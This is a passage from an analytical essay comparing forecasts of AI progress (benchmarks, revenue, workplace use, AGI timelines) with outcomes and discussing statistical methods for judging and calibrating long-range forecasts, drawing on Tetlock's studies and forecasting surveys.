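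Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025. On a set of 15 problems, that would be eight, three more than GPT-5.2 solved. With so few problems, an easier or harder set could easily change a model's score by 20 percentage points. The experts were clearly too cautious, but nobody can tell from this test exactly how far AI is ahead of their forecast.

Todd's account of the time-horizon question also needs correcting. He writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI had reached this in April. But the Forecasting Research Institute gave a baseline of 1.5 hours on 20 April, and METR published the longer result on 8 May, near the end of the survey. That result was above the public's median forecast and just below the medians of the experts and superforecasters. Those two groups' forecasts will probably prove too low, since more than seven months of the year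 remain. One more doubling would take the time horizon past Todd's own forecast of six hours.

Todd ranks superforecasters last, along with the general public, and the results of the 2022 tournament support his ranking. But superforecasters no longer seem so far behind. In spring 2026, their median forecast for this year's time horizon was slightly higher than the experts'. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

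### The forecasters who got 2025 about right

Not everyone underestimated progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI developments in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

| | At the time of forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
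| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

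(Some people answered before the survey's organisers raised the starting scores to include OpenAI's o3 model.)

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Epoch AI also calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it based that judgement on an outcome of 66.3%. The corrected outcome is 72.6%, so the forecast was about 13 points too low.

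These forecasters have a better record than LEAP's members, although they had less information. They forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Most LEAP members, answering in the second half of 2025, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026.

The most likely explanation is who took part. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of its forecasters expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, much sooner than any of the panels did. Their task was also easier in one respect, because they forecast only a year ahead.

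The respondents did less well on the risks of new models. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time.

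Some individuals were much too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one social-media user's forecast that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, would reach 75% by the end of 2025. It reached 37.2%. Someone else expected that a small, continuously learning model at about GPT-4's level would appear within six months, but none did.

### Revenue and use at work

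AI companies have earned more than even bullish forecasters expected. Part of AI Digest's error on revenue came from its starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024 instead of the correct total for the end of that year, about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

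Superforecasters also underestimated AI revenue for 2026. According to Todd, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. He doesn't say when they made the forecast, and the date matters because this figure can grow almost fivefold in a year. His own median forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high.

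Revenue is better evidence than a benchmark score that people find AI useful, but it doesn't show how much of anyone's job AI can do. A company might pay for AI that drafts emails or for AI that writes most of its software, and total revenue wouldn't show which.

The forecasts for AI use at work were closer. Todd reports that most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the true figure was 5.7%. He says the question was about work tasks, but LEAP's forecasts are for the share of American working hours. That share was already about 4.1% in November 2024, so a forecast of 4% meant no growth.

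Portfolio reports that LEAP's experts expect 18% of working hours to involve generative AI by 2030, while the public expects 10%. To reach 18% by the end of 2030, the share would have to grow by about 26% a year from 5.7% at the end of 2025. It grew faster than that, by roughly 35% a year, between November 2024 and the end of 2025. But if it keeps adding the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach only about 13%. The experts' forecast could therefore be too high or too low.

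### AI 2027 and Metaculus

The AI Futures Project has compared real events with AI 2027, its April 2025 scenario in which AI speeds up AI research. The group estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a development that the scenario places two years after publication would take 27 to 34 months. Todd cites the estimate in calling AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts.

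The group's members gave median dates later than the scenario's, so slower progress than in the scenario doesn't mean they were wrong. Revenue has been higher than in the scenario, where the leading AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 70% to 90% figure. First, the group is assessing its own forecast, and it has to decide how much weight to give each development to produce a single figure for pace. Second, the comparison covers only the early part of the scenario, before AI systems doing research sharply accelerate progress. A good record on that part is weak evidence that the acceleration will follow.

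Metaculus's two AGI questions are still open and can't be scored yet, but the median date of one forecast has passed. In early 2023, forecasters gave a 50% chance that a system would meet the easier set of conditions, for "weakly general AI", by January 2026. No system had met them all by then. By itself, this is almost no evidence about the forecasters' skill, because a well-calibrated forecaster's median dates should pass without the event half the time. It does show that AI can reach individual benchmarks earlier than forecast and still miss the median date for a target that combines several tests.

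### From benchmarks to AGI

Forecasters underestimated AI on many benchmarks, which is some reason to think that AGI forecasts made before about 2025 put its arrival too late. Todd attributes many of his own errors to misjudging whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or return to the earlier trend. He often assumed something halfway between, but the faster trend continued. Anyone whose AGI forecast assumed the slower trend should now move it earlier.

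He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a benchmark is still very hard for AI, he argues, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a gain of two percentage points and expects only another two will forecast far too low a score. This mistake directly affects benchmark forecasts, but it needn't affect an AGI forecast that wasn't based on benchmark scores.

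Many forecasters have since corrected for these errors. Steinhardt did so within two years, and Todd says he had done so by the end of 2025. LEAP's experts gave their AGI dates in spring 2026, when they could already see that AI had beaten the panel's forecasts for mathematics and programming. Moving their dates earlier because of those results could count the same news twice. Some adjustment is still reasonable, because their cautious answers about METR's time horizon in the same survey suggest that they hadn't fully corrected. The case for adjusting the AI Impacts dates is stronger, because they come from December 2024.

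People's accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores is also little help in deciding whose AGI dates to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. They were slightly less accurate than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

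Two people can agree about future benchmark scores and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI illustrates this with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI later, largely because he has doubts about what benchmarks measure. For example, RE-Bench tests skills that AI researchers use, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while a real research project may involve millions of lines of code and many tasks running at once.

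Chess turned out to be a misleading benchmark for general ability. Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue eventually played better than any human but could do nothing else. Test results for today's systems are a much better guide to general ability, because the same model can prove theorems, write software and summarise a contract. But jobs such as driving and radiology also involve rare situations and responsibilities that are hard to test.

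If benchmark scores closely predicted how well AI can do whole jobs, the rapid progress of the past two years should eventually affect employment and GDP. Todd acknowledges that it hasn't yet had large effects on either. How much this should reduce someone's confidence in early AGI depends on what effects they expected by now.

Take someone who thinks it equally likely that benchmarks are a good guide to AGI and that they are a poor one. They give AGI by 2040 a 50% chance in the first case and 10% in the second, or 30% overall. Then AI beats their benchmark forecasts by several years. They raise the first figure to 80% but have no reason to change the second:

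0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%

Now suppose they think that the small effects on jobs were twice as likely if benchmarks are a poor guide. The chance that benchmarks are a good guide falls from one half to one third, and their forecast becomes

⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 10% = 33%

Together, the early benchmarks and the quiet labour market have then moved their forecast by only three points. But a factor of two is probably too large an adjustment for the quiet labour market. In March 2025, Todd thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he still expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. Most other forecasters also expected little economic change at first. If those who expected AGI soon and those who didn't both predicted small effects by 2026, then seeing small effects is only weak evidence against AGI arriving soon, and the forecast should be closer to 45% than to 33%.

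## Whether a forecast of AGI can be calibrated

A weather forecaster can check hundreds of 70% forecasts within a few years, but AGI will arrive only once, if at all. Anyone who gives it a 50% chance by 2040 will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it arrives by then, so the outcome can't show that 50% was the wrong probability.

Calibration can only be measured across many forecasts, and even ten are too few to expose a large error. Suppose a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 50% chance each, and only three happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see three or fewer happen 17% of the time. If only 12 out of 40 happened, bad luck would be a poor explanation, because the chance of 12 or fewer is below 1%. The arrival of AGI is a single event, so the evidence has to come from forecasts of other things or from comparing a forecaster's answers with each other.

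### Forecasts made up to 25 years ahead

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little he could learn from. Most of the old forecasts had no probabilities, and many were too vague to judge right or wrong. One from 1964 expected automation in 2000 to include "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, and AGI forecasters today have much the same problem of definition.

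Muehlhauser's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a new study that aimed to check at least 400 long-range forecasts. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the researchers marked the forecast wrong by 13 years, although the forecaster hadn't said when the antennas would first appear. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

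The psychologist Philip Tetlock presented better evidence in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, for which he asked experts for probabilities of political and economic events. According to Open Philanthropy's notes on the book, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for events one or two years away, and by about 16 points for events mostly three to five years away. Their forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes at short range and 13% at longer range. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance" five years out. Muehlhauser had expected a larger fall from that description, but the experts weren't far above chance to begin with.

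Superforecasters did better in Tetlock's next project, though most of its forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were roughly no better than chance at picking the more likely outcome, while superforecasters were clearly better and about as accurate as they were four months before closing. These results are encouraging, but 2040 is much more than a year away.

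Tetlock's only results for much longer periods come from two small side projects. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022.

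| Average Brier score | Years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always giving the true average rate | Always giving 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Border changes and secessions | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

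All these scores are better than 0.25, but when events are rare, so is the score for answering 0% every time. The true average rate is a much harder standard to beat, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known it. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over anyone else.

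The good result for nuclear weapons depends on the only three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Two of them count twice because both groups forecast them. Participants also had to work fast, at about one country a minute. Tetlock and colleagues say they gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success by choosing slow-changing subjects, in what turned out to be a calm period. They present the study as proof that some long-range forecasting is possible, not as a measure of how good it usually is.

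Another question in the 1997 survey, about nuclear war, is more like the AGI question because forecasters had no recent cases to count. The proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. Had there been a nuclear war before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

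Even the specialists' good score doesn't show that their probabilities were right. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true risk might have been 5% a year, in which case the world had a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of getting through the 25 years safely. The specialists' record also doesn't help with the more distant future, because the two groups agreed about it. Their estimates of the chance of nuclear war were 29% and 30% within 50 years, and 40% and 42% within 100.

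### Equivalent questions, different answers

A forecaster can find some errors without waiting for the outcome, for example by checking that questions with the same meaning get the same answer. The 2023 AI Impacts survey failed this coherence test because its two ways of asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) implied different chances of it by 2040, 50% and 29%.

Different people answered the two forms, but suppose that one forecaster had given both numbers. Call them *a* and *b*, and their average *m*. If *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the average Brier score of the two answers is

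((*a* − *x*)² + (*b* − *x*)²) / 2 = (*m* − *x*)² + (*a* − *b*)² / 4

The last term is a penalty for inconsistency, here 0.21² / 4, or 0.011, and it is the same whatever happens. The forecaster would be certain to score better by giving 39.5% both times, and could have worked that out without knowing anything about AI.

Passing this coherence test proves much less than failing it, because someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 1% chance however the question is worded would pass, and so would someone who always gives 99%.

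Tetlock and colleagues also tried a stricter test. If a risk stays constant and the chance over five years is *f*, the chance over *T* five-year periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If the risk stays constant over time, a 20% chance within 5 years becomes 36% within 10 and 67% within 25. The forecasters' answers differed from this rule by eight percentage points on average, and the proliferation specialists came closest to it. But a forecaster who breaks the rule may simply think that the risk changes over time. Ben, the invented forecaster, should break it because he expects AI either to succeed within a few years or to stall.

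### Changes that nobody should see coming

A second test looks at how one forecaster's probability changes over time. Anyone who expects to raise their estimate next year should raise it now, unless they also see enough chance of lowering it. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper that applies this test to language models, states the rule formally. If *b* is a probability and Δ*b* is its next change, then for every starting value *p*

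E[Δ*b* | *b* = *p*] = 0

In words, the average of all the changes a forecaster thinks possible, weighted by how likely each one is, should be zero.

Suppose someone gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance. They think next year's AI systems have a 40% chance of being impressive, which would raise their estimate to 65%, and a 60% chance of being disappointing, which would lower it to 40%. These plans are coherent, because

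0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%

If disappointing systems would instead leave them at 50%, the average would be 56%. They should then say 56% today.

A forecaster can know that a small fall in their probability is likely, as long as a large rise is possible, so the paper's conclusion that the direction of a change should be unpredictable is slightly too strong. This matters a great deal for AGI, because each year without it provides a little evidence.

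### Four years without AGI

Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year, provided that it hasn't arrived already. For a 50% chance over the 14 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2040, the yearly chance must be

1 − (1/2)^(1/14) = 4.8%

| If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of | Chance by the end of 2040 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 2040 |
| 2028 | 45% | 2042 |
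| 2030 | 39% | 2044 |
| 2035 | 22% | 2049 |
| 2039 | 5% | 2053 |

By the end of 2030, this forecaster has dropped from 50% to 39%, and their median date is now four years later. They still hold the beliefs behind their 2026 forecast and have made no mistake, though a newspaper might report that they have lost confidence in AI or that their first forecast was wrong.

The fall in the probability doesn't break the drift rule either. In 2026 the forecaster saw an 18% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2030, which would have sent the 2040 figure to 100%. Averaging over both possibilities gives

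0.18 × 100% + 0.82 × 39% = 50%

The median year has no such balance. During 2027 there is a 95.2% chance that nothing happens and the median moves one year later. There is a 4.8% chance that AGI arrives, 13 years before the old median. The average change is

0.952 × 1 − 0.048 × 13 = +0.3 years

A coherent forecaster can therefore expect their median to move about four months later each year, so the drift test works for the probability of AGI by 2040 but not directly for the median year. A median that moves earlier, as the AI Impacts date has, also reflects more good news about AI progress than the size of the move suggests.

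### How suspicious is a run of rises?

On the same constant-chance assumption, the chance of HLMI by 2040 implied by the AI Impacts surveys rose from about 31% in 2016 to 46% in 2024. This rise does not by itself show that the 2016 respondents were too cautious, or that today's forecasters should adjust their estimates now to match where the trend is heading.

A simple limit shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose a coherent forecaster starts at probability *p*. In the cases where they later reach a higher probability *q*, the event should happen at least a share *q* of the time. These cases can't account for more than the whole of *p*, so

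P(ever reaching *q*) ≤ *p* / *q*

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who starts at 31% has at most a 67% chance of ever reaching 46%, so a rise of that size could easily occur without any error in the forecasts. A rise from 5% to 90% would be much more suspicious, because its chance is under 6%.

Several moves in the same direction aren't proof either. The constant-chance forecaster has an 82% chance of lowering their probability four years in a row. If another forecaster sees a small chance each year of AI progress stalling, their probability of AGI may rise slightly every year that it doesn't stall.

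To establish a real mistake, a critic has to show that the forecaster could have predicted the change from what they already knew. Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint that people reacted too late to METR's findings meets this standard, because AI companies had already been reporting the acceleration for months.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a statistical test for whether forecasters change their minds too much. It compares a belief's movement, which is the sum of its squared changes, with the fall in its uncertainty. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability. For a coherent forecaster, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. Someone who goes from 40% to 60%, back to 40% and up to 60% again has a movement of 0.12 (3 × 0.2²) but is exactly as uncertain as at the start. People who do this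 regularly are overreacting to news.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains that the test needs many separate series of beliefs, because the equality holds only on average. Forecasts of AGI provide very few. Even if the Forecasting Research Institute asked its hundreds of experts about 2040 every year, they would all be reacting to the same news about the same event, so their answers would be closer to one series than to hundreds.

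Language models are easier to test this way because researchers can give them as many questions as they like. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) checks whether a model's starting belief predicts its next change. If high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall, the model is becoming entrenched, while the opposite pattern means it overreacts. Researchers could run the same check on AI forecasters before anyone relied on their AGI dates, though passing it would show only that the forecasters handle new evidence sensibly.

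### Scoring questions that resolve sooner

Forecasters can build a record on questions that resolve soon and have some bearing on AGI. A question is useful if the answer is hard to guess and would change the AGI forecast a lot. If *q* is the chance of a "yes" and *d* is the gap between the AGI probabilities that would follow a "yes" and a "no", the expected fall in uncertainty is

*q*(1 − *q*) × *d*²

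In the example about a superhuman AI researcher, the first forecaster gave it a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 85% if it arrives then and 45% if it doesn't. Learning whether it arrived then should remove about 18% of this forecaster's uncertainty about AGI by 2040 (0.04 out of 0.23). The sceptic's figures were 15%, 60% and 35%, so learning the answer should remove only about 3% of theirs.

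Everyone else will still be better able to judge which forecaster understands AI better once they see the result at the end of 2027. If the superhuman researcher exists by then, the odds that the first forecaster is the better guide rise by a factor of 3.3 (50/15). If it doesn't, the odds shift towards the sceptic by a factor of 1.7 (85/50). Tetlock and colleagues want rival camps to agree on such numbers in advance, and to take turns choosing questions they expect the other side to get wrong. This would make it harder for the losers to explain a result away.

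It may also work better than debate. Four months of argument in the 2022 tournament didn't materially change the views of the specialists or the superforecasters (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

Splitting a forecast into parts can also reveal errors that the overall forecast hides. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both gave an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea within ten years. One thought the regime had a 20% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other thought it had a 90% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 20% chance of getting the bomb. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so both would have scored a poor 0.67 on the overall forecast. On the separate parts, the first person would have scored 0.64 for survival and 0.01 for the bomb, and the second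 person the reverse.

For AGI, the difficulty is choosing the parts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive". Accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks has so far differed little between people who expect AGI soon and people who don't. The outcome at the end of 2027 won't show whether 85% and 45% were the right probabilities for 2040, because only one of them will still apply, and it will be another forecast of a single distant event.

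### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Another approach is to reward forecasters straight away for matching other good forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using questions that they could also check against reality. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

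People paid for accuracy and people paid to match the panel did almost equally well. Scores are errors measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better. The median score was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered people's whole range of estimates instead of only the middle one, people paid for accuracy did somewhat better than those paid to match the panel (−0.61 against −0.51).

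Paying people to match a panel's forecast works only if the best way to match it is to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters asked to predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who win a prize if they agree. They could agree by all doing careful research, but also by all writing zero or copying the first figure from a web search. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the research, the others have to do it too.

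A web search about AGI quickly turns up the Metaculus median or a survey date. People would be tempted to agree on one of those numbers, and the prizes might then go to those who repeated it.

Shared bias is a bigger problem. Karger and colleagues argue that participants have little reason to expect bias from a panel with a strong record. That's reasonable in most fields, but superforecasters have underestimated AI before, as they did with the mathematical olympiad. A participant with a higher, more accurate forecast would have earned more by copying the panel's low number than by giving their own.

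People with private information have a similar incentive to ignore it. Karger and colleagues suggest using big teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) that the whole team misses it. That works for an obscure article, but not for an unreleased AI system that has been seen only by one company's staff, who can't discuss it.

The method is therefore better at getting people to work hard on a question about 2040 than at correcting their shared errors. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that the gains from such methods may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

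### Adjusting the pooled figure

Analysts can also try to improve a group's forecast after collecting it. Averaging cancels out random errors, but the result is not extreme enough when people hold different evidence. If two doctors each suspect an illness because of different symptoms, the patient is more likely to have it than either doctor thinks.

Tetlock and colleagues compared a plain average of forecasts with a method that moves the pooled forecast further from a starting probability, to account for forecasters having separate evidence. With enough forecasters, the adjusted forecast was more accurate at 5 and 10 years, and the plain average was slightly more accurate at 25. They suggest that specialised knowledge still helps over a decade, while disagreement over 25 years is mostly random error. The year 2040 is 14 years away, between the 10-year and 25-year horizons.

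The adjustment also needs a starting probability. For nuclear proliferation, this was the average rate of change, but AGI has no such rate. Suppose two forecasters with entirely separate evidence each put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 40%.

| Starting probability before either saw any evidence | Each forecaster alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 64% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | 23% |

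If both forecasters started at 20%, each found evidence for AGI by 2040, and the two pieces of evidence together are stronger than either alone. If they started at 60%, each found evidence against it. The same two forecasts can therefore justify a combined estimate of 64% or 23%, depending on their starting probability, which nobody can measure. AGI forecasters share much of their evidence, so any adjustment should be much smaller.

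An analyst could instead correct for a group's past errors. If events that the group put at 30% had happened half the time, the analyst could adjust its next 30% forecast to 50%. But this requires a set of comparable forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of one among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. The closest substitutes are past forecasts about benchmarks and about whole jobs. Correcting for errors in the benchmark forecasts would raise the estimated chance of AGI by 2040, while correcting for errors in the job forecasts would lower it.
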